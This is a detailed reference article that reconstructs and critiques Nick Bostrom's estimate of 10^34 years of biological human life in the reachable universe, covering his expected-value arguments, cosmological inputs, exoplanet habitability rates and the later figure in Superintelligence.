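# Bostrom's estimate of 10^34 years of biological human life in a settled universe

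## What Bostrom claimed and what the number was for

The figure of 10^34 years is an estimate of how much biological human life could ever exist in the part of the universe that humanity can still reach. It adds up the years lived by every person. The figure comes from one sentence and one footnote in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, wanted to estimate how much humanity would lose by dying out early.

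The article is about existential risk, which Bostrom defines as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe occurs if such a risk comes true. Besides extinction, he counts three other kinds of catastrophe: humanity survives but never reaches mature technology, reaches it but makes irremediably poor use of it, or makes a good start at that stage but then ruins its prospects.

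Bostrom thinks such outcomes are so bad mainly because of the future they remove. He borrows a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Measuring that difference requires counting the people who would have lived.

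Counting lives measures the loss only on certain views about value, and Bostrom states his assumptions before he gives any totals. He supposes that a person's life usually has significant positive value and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also supposes that, for lives of the same length and quality, it does not matter when a life takes place, or whether the person already exists or would come into existence only because of choices people make now. He presents these assumptions as the simplest version of one important family of moral theories, and says he will not try to settle whether that family is right.

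### Three estimates in two units

Bostrom's first estimate covers only Earth. He takes Parfit's billion years and assumes that at least a billion people, about an eighth of today's population, could live on the planet sustainably. That gives 10^18 life-years, where a life-year is one year lived by one person. Bostrom states this estimate in lives, and at a century per life it comes to 10^16.

He then says that the relevant question is how many descendants humanity could have in total, wherever they live. He gives 10^34 as "one lower bound" on the biological human life-years in the reachable universe, meaning the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach at up to the speed of light. A footnote lists the astronomical inputs and the guesses about habitable planets. His previous paragraph counted lives rather than life-years.

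The last of the three estimates is for a future in which minds mostly run on computers, as software emulations of human brains. Bostrom puts its lower bound at 10^54 life-years, as those minds would experience them. He credits the key input to the futurist Robert Bradbury, who estimated that one star could power 10^42 operations a second on very efficient hardware. Bostrom assumes that emulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second and that the average star lasts 5 billion years. One star could then run 10^25 minds at a time and support 5 × 10^34 life-years over its life, more than the biological estimate of 10^34 for the whole reachable universe.

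(The article also gives the 10^54 life-years as 10^71 computational operations. That looks like a slip. It is what one gets by multiplying years by operations per second, and putting in the 30 million or so seconds in a year raises it to about 3 × 10^78. The life-year figure does not depend on it.)

Bostrom converts 10^54 life-years into 10^52 lives of ordinary length by dividing by a hundred, which assumes that each life lasts a century. He never does this for the biological figure, but others have. Effective Altruism Concepts' *number of future people* gives his result as 10^32 humans with a normal lifespan. This is the same estimate as 10^34 life-years, although a reader who sees the two numbers in different places could easily mistake one for a correction of the other.

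| Estimate | Life-years | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans, Earth only | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| Biological humans, reachable universe | 10^34 | 10^32 |
| Minds run on computers, reachable universe | 10^54 | 10^52 |

Leaving Earth multiplies the estimate by 10^16, and leaving biology multiplies it by another 10^20.

In mathematics, a lower bound is a value that the true quantity equals or exceeds. Bostrom's figure concerns how much life there could be. Nobody has a comparable lower bound on how much there will be, since humanity might not survive the millennium. Even as a claim about what is possible, the label is generous. A product of several guesses is a safe lower bound only if the guesses err on the low side, and Bostrom concedes in his footnote that three of the inputs to the 10^34 figure are debatable. He argues that a few orders of magnitude either way would leave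 the total astronomical. A page later, he calls the 10^54 figure an "allegedly lower bound".

### Which numbers carry the argument

The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. Likewise, a small reduction in the probability of extinction is worth that reduction multiplied by the value of everything extinction would destroy.

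Bostrom first uses his smallest estimate, 10^16 lives, which ignores both space settlement and computer minds. He considers cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, for instance from 20 per cent to 19.999999 per cent. Multiplying that reduction in probability, 10^-8, by 10^16 lives gives 10^8, or a hundred million lives, which he expresses as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

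The stronger version uses the largest of the three estimates, 10^52 computer lives. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then considers a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, and concludes that even this is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That would be 10^20 lives, but 10^50 × 10^-20 is 10^30. The mismatch has puzzled at least one reader, who set up the same sum in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, so correcting it helps Bostrom's case.

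The 10^34 figure appears in neither calculation. With the modest cut of 10^-8, the corresponding 10^32 biological lives give 10^24 expected lives, or a trillion trillion, which is far more than the modest version of the argument needs. With the stronger version's assumptions, a 1 per cent chance and a cut of 10^-20, they give 10^10, or ten billion. That is only ten times the billion lives Bostrom uses for comparison, so the biological estimate only just supports the stronger version, and an error of "a few orders of magnitude" in the inputs could reverse the result.

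The 10^34 figure may also support the first sum indirectly. That sum requires 10^16 to be an expected number of lives, but Bostrom has shown only that the Earth has room for that many. Suppose that humanity, having escaped the catastrophe in question, had only a one in a thousand chance of lasting the full billion years. The Earth-bound future would then contribute about 10^13 expected lives, and the same cut in risk would be worth 100,000 lives instead of a hundred million. (Futures that end partway through would add something to this.) Bostrom does not explain how he gets from the number of lives the Earth could hold to the expected number. The larger estimates could fill the gap, since a one in 10^16 chance of a future with 10^32 lives adds 10^16 to the expected total. But that argument relies on the 10^34 figure after all, and on multiplying huge values by minute probabilities, a practice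 Bostrom lists in another footnote among the unresolved problems of this kind of ethics.

The space estimate also explains why his definition covers more than extinction. If humanity lived on Earth for a billion years but never developed the technology to leave, there would be 10^16 human lives. Bostrom would still class this as an existential catastrophe, under the heading of permanent stagnation, because settling space could have allowed 10^32 lives, or 10^16 times as many.

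Bostrom draws from this argument a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He claims that reducing existential risk should dominate when people act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, but he does not treat the rule as absolute, since there are clearly other moral ends.

The arithmetic mostly depends on the value assumptions. Someone who gives weight only to people already alive would multiply about eight billion lives by 10^-8 and get 80. Saving that many lives is good and might well justify some spending, but it does not override every other cause. Bostrom does offer reasons for concern about extinction that involve no counting. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics about the future on loyalty to humanity as a shared, ongoing project, and he suggests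 that each generation may have a duty to hand on what it inherited. He also notes the contrary view of the philosopher James Lenman, who has argued that it largely does not matter when humanity ends, provided it is not too soon. The 10^34 estimate matters to people who add up lives, but none of these positions depends on it.

### The estimates of 2003 and 2005

Bostrom had been making estimates of this kind for ten years. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he considered the Virgo Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of its stars at roughly 10^13 and supposed that 10^10 people could live around an average star, which makes 10^23 people alive at the same time. Converting this population into a number of lives or life-years requires knowing how long it lasts. If it lasts a century, and people live for a century, it comes to 10^23 lives.

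The paper begins with the lives lost to delay, which on these figures come to 10^23 for each century the supercluster stays empty. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research group Forethought, presents this as a conclusion for "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians", people who judge outcomes by the total amount of wellbeing and value a gamble at its expected value. That qualification is fair, and it also applies to the main calculations from 2013.

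Two years later he took the argument to a general audience in a TED talk, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (2005). With six billion people alive, he said, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was equivalent to saving 60 million lives. If future generations were counted too, and humanity could eventually colonise the Virgo Supercluster, the same reduction could be equivalent to saving "10 to the power of 32" lives.

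If 10^32 is one per cent of the total, the total is 10^34, the same number as in the 2013 estimate. The match with the 2005 talk is probably a coincidence, because the talk gives no unit. The transcript of Bostrom's talk on English-Video.net and the one in Kekenet's *TED十佳演讲之寻找真理* (2016), from a Chinese site for language learners, have the same wording here, with no noun after the number. Lives are the natural reading, since the sentence about 60 million lives comes shortly before, and one listener read it that way in *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk and setting priorities*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But 10^34 lives would be 10^36 life-years, a hundred times the 2013 figure. The totals agree only if the unit was life-years.

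A population of 10^23, the figure in the 2003 paper, would live 10^32 life-years over a billion years. It is also possible that Bostrom meant that total and mistakenly attached it to a single percentage point, in which case he did not mean to imply 10^34. This is a guess, and the wording of the talk neither confirms it nor rules it out.

The two estimates also cover different regions. The 2005 number is for one supercluster, while the 2013 number is for everything within reach, which contains a great many superclusters. The later estimate assumes much thinner settlement, which brings the two totals closer together. In 2003 Bostrom allowed ten billion people per star, and in 2013 he allowed a billion people for every thousand stars, or a million per star.

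## From the size of the reachable universe to a number of stars

Getting a total from a million people per star requires the number of stars, which Bostrom's article never states. Readers have to derive it from the first half of footnote 7, which is attached to the 10^34 figure. There Bostrom lists a "maximal reachable co-moving distance" of 4.74 gigaparsecs, a baryonic matter density of 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre, and a "luminosity ratio of stars ~100".

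A gigaparsec is about 3.26 billion light-years, so the distance is about 15.5 billion light-years. Baryonic matter is ordinary matter made of atoms. Co-moving distance leaves out the expansion of space, so a galaxy that moves only with the expansion always has the same co-moving distance, equal to its distance today.

### Why there is a limit

Light from Earth crosses one light-year of space every year, but the space ahead of it keeps stretching. Once the distances between galaxies have doubled, the light passes only half as many galaxies each year as before. The expansion is speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. If the expansion were slowing down instead, the light would eventually reach any galaxy.

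In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how far light emitted today can ever travel. On the standard model of cosmology, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light then covers half as much co-moving distance in each doubling period as in the one before, so the total distance it can cover is finite, like the sum of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on. If space expanded at exactly that rate from today, the total would be 17.3 billion light-years. Space is still expanding slightly faster than that, which reduces the limit to 16.5 billion light-years on Ord's figures. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe lie within that distance.

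Bostrom's slightly smaller radius comes from Gott, Jurić and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe* (2005), who wanted to fit everything from the Earth's core to the edge of the visible universe on one wall chart. They calculate how far light travels in co-moving terms by integrating time divided by the scale of the universe:

η = ∫ dt / a(t)

a(t) is the size of the universe at time t compared with today. The unit of distance is the Hubble radius, the speed of light divided by the present rate of expansion, which they put at 4,220 megaparsecs. Light that set out at the Big Bang has covered 3.38 Hubble radii so far and will have covered 4.50 after an infinite time. A signal sent now can therefore cover at most the difference, 1.12 Hubble radii, which is 4,740 megaparsecs, or 4.74 gigaparsecs.

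The physicist Jeremy Heyl gets 1.123 Hubble radii in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (2005), which Bostrom also cites. Heyl assumes the same mix of 27 per cent matter and 73 per cent dark energy, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the cosmological assumptions. Ord's newer inputs enlarge the volume by about a fifth, which makes little difference here.

### Three inputs, one star count

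The rest is multiplication and division:

1. A sphere with a radius of 4.74 gigaparsecs has a volume of 1.31 × 10^79 cubic metres.
2. At 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre, it holds 6.0 × 10^51 kilograms of ordinary matter.
3. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so this is 3.0 × 10^21 solar masses.
4. Dividing by 100 leaves 3.0 × 10^19 stars.

The last step is an inference, because "luminosity ratio of stars" is not a standard expression and Bostrom does not explain it. Astronomers use a mass-to-light ratio, which compares a region's mass with its light output, both measured relative to the Sun. If Bostrom means this ratio, a hundred solar masses of ordinary matter produce as much light as one Sun, and he counts each Sun's worth of light as one star.

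Footnote 8, which gives an estimate for minds run on computers, supports this reading. Bostrom says this estimate uses the same cosmological figures. If each star supports 5 × 10^34 life-years of computer minds, 3 × 10^19 stars give 1.5 × 10^54 life-years, which matches the published 10^54. Without the division by 100, the result would be 10^56.

### Is 3 × 10^19 about right?

The star count looks low. Gott and colleagues estimate that there are 5 × 10^9 stars per cubic megaparsec. At that density, Bostrom's sphere would hold 2.2 × 10^21 stars, over 70 times as many. Gott and colleagues also state that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars.

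Most of the gap comes from counting stars rather than Suns' worth of light. Gott and colleagues put the average star's output in blue light at about a twentieth of the Sun's, so 3 × 10^19 Suns' worth of light would come from about 6 × 10^20 stars. They also assume about twice as much starlight per unit of volume, and then nearly double their star density to allow for elliptical galaxies, which have more stars for the same light. Together, these two differences account for the remaining factor of nearly four.

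Bostrom's way of counting stars is reasonable for computer minds, because their number depends on how much power the stars put out. It works less well for counting planets, because dim stars have planets too.

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars with an average mass half that of the Sun. The top of that range is hard to believe because it implies 5 trillion stars per galaxy, and the Milky Way, a fairly large galaxy, has about 200 billion.

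Even the bottom of the range may be a little high. Ord estimates that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter. At the densities Gott and colleagues use, the other 2 per cent comes to about 3.4 × 10^20 solar masses inside Bostrom's sphere. If it were all in stars of half a solar mass, there would be about 7 × 10^20 of them. This ceiling is rough because the percentage is rounded, but it is close to the 6 × 10^20 estimated from starlight.

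| Basis | Stars within reach of light |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's footnote, as reconstructed | 3 × 10^19 |
| The same starlight, shared among stars of average brightness | 6 × 10^20 |
| Ceiling from the mass available for stars | 7 × 10^20 |
| Gott and colleagues' star density | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Ord's range | 10^21 to 10^23 |

I infer from these figures that Bostrom undercounts stars by a factor of 20 or more, which is acceptable because his estimate is meant as a lower bound.

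### Travelling slower than light

The radius is the farthest light could reach, and settlers would have to travel more slowly. A ship travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can cover only that fraction of the distance, and volume grows with the cube of distance. Ord notes that at 10 per cent of light speed, only a thousandth of the matter is within reach.

Keeping a constant speed is difficult because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. The ship has to accelerate repeatedly along the way.

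In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg chose their speeds by considering how a probe could stop. Their probe would carry a self-copying machine of 30 grams and fuel only for braking, because a fixed launcher would get it up to speed. It could brake from 50 per cent of light speed with a fission rocket, at a launch mass of 35 tonnes; from 80 per cent with fusion, at 15 tonnes; and from 99 per cent with antimatter, at 5 kilograms.

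A summary of their paper on the forum LessWrong puts the number of reachable galaxies at 116 million, 762 million and 4.13 billion respectively. Going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the number by about 36, whereas the cube rule predicts a factor of only 8. The difference arises because the probes coast, losing speed as they travel. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that a probe launched once at half the speed of light reaches 1.24 gigaparsecs, while one that constantly regains its speed reaches 2.36 and one that stops every billion years for another push reaches 2.31.

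A radius of 1.24 gigaparsecs encloses less than 2 per cent of the volume that light can reach. On the fuller count of 6 × 10^20 stars in the reachable volume, about 10^19 lie within that radius, a third of Bostrom's number. So the undercount of stars roughly offsets the assumption of light-speed travel, if probes can travel at half the speed of light.

Slower ships could reach far fewer stars. The astronomer Abraham Loeb (2022), in *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity*, calculates that an object coasting at 10 per cent of light speed will never get further than 260 megaparsecs. A sphere of that radius has about one part in 6,000 of Bostrom's volume. At 1 per cent of light speed, which is still a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets launched so far, the limit is 26 megaparsecs, not much beyond the nearest large cluster of galaxies. Ord points out that a ship travelling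 below about 0.2 per cent of light speed may not escape the Milky Way. Humanity would then have a couple of hundred billion stars, over a hundred million times fewer than Bostrom's calculation needs.

None of these probes carries people, though the estimate is of biological human life. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a ship with human couples and a factory on board, but think it impractical because it would weigh thousands of tonnes. Presumably machines would arrive first and somehow raise the first inhabitants.

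Heyl also considers a rocket with a human crew, which accelerates at a rate that feels like Earth's gravity and then turns round to brake. Because time passes more slowly on a ship near light speed, the crew could cover 99 per cent of the maximum distance in about a century by their own clocks. But the ship's time would have to run more than ten billion times slower than time outside. Sandberg calculates that a metre-wide cube moving through the gas inside a galaxy would reach the melting point of iron when its time ran only about 12 times slower. Gas between galaxies is far thinner, but not nearly thin enough for Heyl's rocket to survive.

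Long journeys also affect which stars are still shining on arrival. Ord calculates that, even at light speed, it takes 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99 per cent. Footnote 8 assumes that stars last 5 billion years on average and that no new ones form. On those assumptions, most of the stars in the estimate would burn out before anyone reached them. In reality, star formation should go on for at least a trillion years and the smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions, so settlers would still find stars, though dimmer ones on average than today's.

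Setting out late has a much smaller effect. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the now reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent.

### Dark energy and rival civilisations

Every distance so far assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant. This is true if w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, is exactly −1. Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1.

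An error of that size would have little effect on the star count. Recalculating the 4.74 gigaparsec limit with w at −0.9 moves it outward by about 18 per cent and increases the volume by 64 per cent. With w at −1.1, the volume shrinks by about a third.

If w were closer to −1/3, the acceleration would be weaker and the limit on reachable distance would be farther away. Heyl shows that the limit disappears if w is −1/3 or higher. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, an outcome called the Big Rip, and civilization would have less time and less reachable space.

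In these cases, w is constant. Galaxy surveys such as the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) test whether it changes over time. If dark energy weakened, more galaxies would be within reach, and if the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no final limit on how many could be reached. Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources, partly because most matter may have decayed before anyone reached it and partly because other civilisations would be expanding too.

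Competition from alien civilisations could reduce humanity's share even if dark energy is constant. The economist Robin Hanson calls civilisations that spread out and take over what they reach "grabby aliens". Bostrom allows for opposition from them in another footnote, but he doesn't reduce the 10^34 figure to account for it. Sandberg assumes that whoever settles a place first keeps it, because the occupants could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader worse off.

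Suppose that other civilisations 3 billion light-years away in every direction began expanding at the same time and speed as humanity. The frontiers would meet halfway, leaving humanity a sphere with a radius of 1.5 billion light-years. That is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's volume, and would cut his 3 × 10^19 stars to about 3 × 10^16. Humanity would reach fewer stars if the other civilisations had started earlier.

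Seeing no sign of such neighbours is only weak evidence against them. Ord explains that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already come halfway to Earth by the time its first light gets here, and one expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as it became visible.

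## From stars to years of human life: planets, population and duration

To convert 3 × 10^19 stars into years of human life, Bostrom assumes in footnote 7 that there is one habitable planet per 1,000 stars and that each such planet could support a population of one billion for a billion years.

1. 3 × 10^19 stars with one habitable planet per 1,000 stars have 3 × 10^16 habitable planets.
2. At a billion people per planet, 3 × 10^25 people are alive at any one time.
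3. Over a billion years, they live 3 × 10^34 life-years.

The calculation multiplies 3 × 10^16 planets by 10^18 life-years each, the same amount Bostrom allows for Earth in his smallest estimate. The product is 3 × 10^34 life-years, which he reports as 10^34.

The billion years in the biological estimate is how long each planet stays habitable, not how long its star lasts. The average stellar lifetime of 5 billion years in footnote 8 applies only to minds run on computers, which could draw on a star's power for as long as it shone. Using 5 billion years in the biological calculation would give 1.5 × 10^35 life-years, which does not match the published figure.

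### How many planets?

Nobody has measured how many planets people could live on. Astronomers try to measure a simpler quantity, eta-Earth (η⊕), which is the average number of rocky planets in the habitable zone per Sun-like star. The habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. "Sun-like" usually covers stars of classes F, G and K, which range from somewhat hotter than the Sun to much cooler.

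Most of the evidence comes from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which monitored more than 150,000 such stars for four years and recorded the slight dimming when a planet crossed in front of one. An early analysis, *The Occurrence Rate of Earth Analog Planets Orbiting Sunlike Stars* (2011), put η⊕ at 1.1 per cent for a zone of 0.95 to 1.37 times Earth's distance from the Sun, and at 2.8 per cent for a zone of 0.75 to 1.8 times that distance.

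Later estimates are mostly much higher. *The Occurrence of Rocky Habitable Zone Planets Around Solar-Like Stars* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2020) uses Kepler's final catalogue to estimate 0.37 to 0.60 planets per star for a conservative definition of the habitable zone, and 0.58 to 0.88 for an optimistic one. The two ends of each range reflect opposite assumptions about how many planets Kepler missed on long orbits. Statistical error adds further uncertainty, so the 0.37 could easily be 0.16 or 0.85.

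The errors are this large because the catalogue contains only nine candidates near the habitable zone with a radius of up to 1.5 times Earth's. Kepler registered a planet only after recording it crossing its star three times, so four years of observation ruled out any orbit longer than 710 days. The stars' brightness also turned out to vary about 50 per cent more than the Sun's, which hid small planets. NASA extended the mission to compensate, but the telescope then lost the ability to point precisely.

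Astronomers therefore extrapolate from planets that are easier to detect, which tend to be larger or closer to their stars. According to *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025), published values differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because of this extrapolation and partly because research groups use different definitions and data.

One of the newest estimates is lower than that of Bryson and colleagues. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) accounts for some of Kepler's stars having an unseen companion, whose light makes a planet's crossing harder to detect. If the model assumes that the planets circle the companion, η⊕ is between 11 and 25 per cent, depending on the width of the zone and how common companions are. This too is a long extrapolation, because the model is based on planets with orbits of less than 100 days and the conservative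 zone begins at 363 days.

Bostrom's figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to all stars, so a fair comparison must include stars that are not Sun-like. In his later book *Superintelligence*, he puts the Sun-like share of nearby stars at 22.7 per cent. The last column below uses that share and excludes planets around red dwarfs, the small, dim class M stars that make up most of the rest.

| Estimate | Planets per 100 Sun-like stars | Planets per 1,000 stars of all kinds |
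|---|---|---|
| *The Occurrence Rate of Earth Analog Planets Orbiting Sunlike Stars* | 1.1 to 2.8 | 2.5 to 6 |
| Bryson and colleagues, conservative zone | 37 to 60 | 84 to 136 |
| Bryson and colleagues, optimistic zone | 58 to 88 | 132 to 200 |
| *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* | 11 to 25 | 25 to 57 |
| Bostrom (2013), habitable planets | not given | 1 |

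At the 2020 and 2026 rates, Bostrom's figure would be right if between one in 25 and one in 200 of these planets were livable. Because he undercounted the stars, the share required is even smaller. With 6 × 10^20 stars within reach and η⊕ at 11 per cent, there would be about 1.5 × 10^19 Earth-sized planets in habitable zones around Sun-like stars, and only one in 500 of them would have to be livable.

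Some discount of this kind is necessary because a planet in the habitable zone can be deadly to people. The review *Characterizing Exoplanet Habitability* (2019) uses "potentially habitable" for planets that are probably rocky and orbit at the right distance. Mars meets both criteria. Its radius is 0.53 times Earth's, just above the minimum of 0.5 that Bryson and colleagues set, and its orbit lies inside the conservative zone, yet a person on its surface without a pressure suit would die within minutes. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) notes that astronomers often use "Earth-like" and "Earth-sized" interchangeably, because an Earth-sized planet in the zone is probably made mainly of rock. Such a planet may still lack air, water or dry land. Near the outer edge of the zone, a planet needs a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere to stay warm, and people could not breathe it.

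Oxygen may be the hardest requirement. Earth's oxygen comes from photosynthesis, and for most of the planet's history there was too little of it for humans. If settlers need planets that already have breathable air, the fraction of stars with habitable planets depends on how often life begins and goes on to produce oxygen. Astronomers have no idea how often that happens, and an estimate of one star in 1,000 could be far too high.

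If settlers could terraform planets, altering them until people can live there, the habitable fraction would depend on what engineers can convert. The measured rates would then be a reasonable starting point, and Mars would count again, as might large moons. The 2019 review cites estimates that about 6 to 12 per cent of stars have a giant planet in the optimistic zone. If each of those planets has more than one moon, moons in the zone could be as common as rocky planets. Nobody has terraformed anything, but a civilisation able to settle other galaxies would have had a long time to learn. I think 1 in 1,000 is low if terraforming works, but there is little evidence for the figure if it does not.

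### A billion people for a billion years

Earth had roughly a billion people in 1800, before modern farming. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Newberry (2021) finds that published estimates of how many people Earth can sustain start at two billion, so Bostrom's population figure is below all of them. Almost all the estimates exceed four billion, and a few are in the hundreds or thousands of billions.

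Newberry describes Bostrom as assuming a billion people per star system. That overstates the density, because Bostrom assumes a billion people only for systems with a habitable planet.

Bostrom's estimate also assumes that the population lasts a billion years. Humanity has numbered more than a billion for about two centuries, or one five-millionth of that time. Newberry considers a million years a reasonable estimate of how long humans would survive on Earth if they faced only natural risks. A planet in a settled galaxy would have an advantage over Earth because people from neighbouring planets could repopulate it after a disaster.

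A billion years is a reasonable estimate of how long a planet stays habitable. Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity* gives Earth another 1 to 1.5 billion years before the Sun makes it too hot for people. The Sun will shine steadily for about another 5 billion years, so a planet can become unlivable long before its star dies. Settlers who could shade a planet, or move to one farther out, would get more time from the same star.

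Red dwarfs brighten so slowly that a planet could stay in the habitable zone for hundreds of billions of years, or for trillions around the smallest stars. The planet would have to orbit very close to its star to be warm enough, so one side would probably face the star permanently, and flares might strip away the atmosphere. If people could live on such planets anyway, each planet would support up to a thousand times as many years of human life as Bostrom assumes.

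### Stars that die before anyone arrives

Multiplying the number of stars by a billion years leaves out travel time, and many of today's stars will burn out before settlers reach them.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate, although Bostrom does not do so and the figures here are this reference's own calculation. Suppose that distances double every 12 billion years, as they eventually will. After t billion years, light that leaves today has covered this share of its limiting distance:

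1 − 2^(−t/12)

After 10 billion years the share is 44 per cent. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the light has passed through only 8 or 9 per cent of the reachable volume, a little under a tenth. After 5 billion years it has passed through less than 2 per cent. (Space is expanding slightly faster today than the formula assumes, but a fuller calculation with the present mix of matter and dark energy also gives 44 per cent at 10 billion years.)

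How far the estimate falls depends on which stars are still shining when settlers arrive. For a harsh case, suppose that settlers can use only Sun-like stars that already exist, and that the remaining lifetimes of these stars are spread evenly between zero and 10 billion years, for an average of 5 billion, as in footnote 8. Suppose also that a planet counts only if its star has at least a billion years left when the settlers arrive. Travelling at the speed of light, they would reach about 2 per cent of the planets in the estimate in time, and the total would fall from 3 × 10^34 life-years to about 5 × 10^32.

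The real loss should be much smaller, because settlers could also use red dwarfs and stars that have yet to form. Many K stars last for tens of billions of years, and Newberry estimates that star formation will end in about 10 trillion years. People who arrived late in a galaxy could stay for much more than a billion years by moving to younger stars as the old ones died. But defending the estimate this way means relying on red dwarfs and future stars, while the measured planet rates are for Sun-like stars that exist now.

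### How far the total could move

The table below changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at Bostrom's values. The last row changes all four together.

| Factor | Low | Published | High | Life-years with the low value | Life-years with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 5 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^36 |
| Habitable planets per star | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 10^-1 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^36 |
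| People per planet | 10^8 | 10^9 | 10^10 | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^35 |
| Years per planet | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^37 |
| All four together | | | | 5 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^42 |

The low star count assumes ships that coast at 10 per cent of light speed, and the high one uses the star density from Gott and colleagues. A million years is Newberry's figure for humanity's natural lifespan, and a trillion years would require living around red dwarfs. The low values for planets and people are guesses.

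Bostrom is right that changing any single factor in the table by a few orders of magnitude makes little difference. The largest single-factor reduction leaves 5 × 10^30 life-years, still 5 trillion times his estimate for Earth alone. Even with all four factors low, the total is 500,000 times the Earth estimate.

The uncertainty is larger than "a few orders of magnitude", however, because the bottom row spans more than 18. The four errors would be very unlikely to all fall in the same direction if they were independent, but they probably are not. A civilisation that never built fast ships might well fail at terraforming too, and its settlements might not last.

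Whether such errors matter also depends on how someone uses the number. Every total in the table exceeds the 10^16 lives required for the modest version of Bostrom's argument, but the margin for the stronger version is only about a factor of ten.

A table of positive numbers also leaves out the possibility that one factor is zero. If no reachable planet has breathable air and terraforming is impossible, planets beyond Earth add nothing to the total, however many stars there are.

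### The larger estimate in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to the calculation a year later in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. He estimates that probes travelling at 50 per cent of light speed could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and probes at 99 per cent about 2 × 10^20. He assumes that 10 per cent of stars have a planet people could live on, after terraforming if necessary. He again assumes that each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years. Allowing a century per life, he arrives at about 10^35 human lives.

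The new figure of 10^35 counts lives, while the earlier article's 10^34 counts life-years. At a century per life, 10^35 lives are 10^37 life-years, about 330 times the unrounded 2013 result of 3 × 10^34. The habitable fraction rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which accounts for a factor of 100, and the star count rises from 3 × 10^19 to a round 10^20, which accounts for a factor of 3.3.

The published total matches only the result for the faster probes. They would reach 2 × 10^20 stars, which gives 2 × 10^35 lives, a figure Bostrom evidently rounds down. The slower probes would reach 6 × 10^18 stars, which gives 6 × 10^33 lives, but even they would give 20 times as many life-years as the 2013 calculation.

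The star count goes up, even though the probes are slower than light, because Bostrom has changed his method. In place of the division by 100, he assumes in an endnote that 10 per cent of ordinary matter is in galaxies, that stars make up about 80 per cent of that, and that the average star has 0.7 times the mass of the Sun. The same amount of matter then yields 11 times as many stars. (The endnote seems to contain a slip. It gives the density of ordinary matter as 9.9 × 10^-30 grams per cubic centimetre, which is 22 times the 2013 value and is really the density of everything in the universe, dark matter and dark energy included. Both published star counts come out correctly with the 2013 density, so the slip probably did not affect them.)

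To estimate the habitable fraction, Bostrom cites a 2012 prediction by the astronomer Wesley Traub that a third of Sun-like stars have a rocky planet in the habitable zone. Since 22.7 per cent of nearby stars are Sun-like, this gives 7.6 per cent of all stars. Bostrom calls this a crude estimate and notes that red dwarfs might add more. The 2026 rates would lower the 7.6 per cent to between 2.5 and 6 per cent, so his figure of 10 per cent now depends partly on red dwarfs, and it requires terraforming in any case.

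The book also suggests how biological people could settle planets at such distances without making the journey. AI systems could carry human genomes as data, synthesise the DNA on arrival, and then incubate and raise the first generation.

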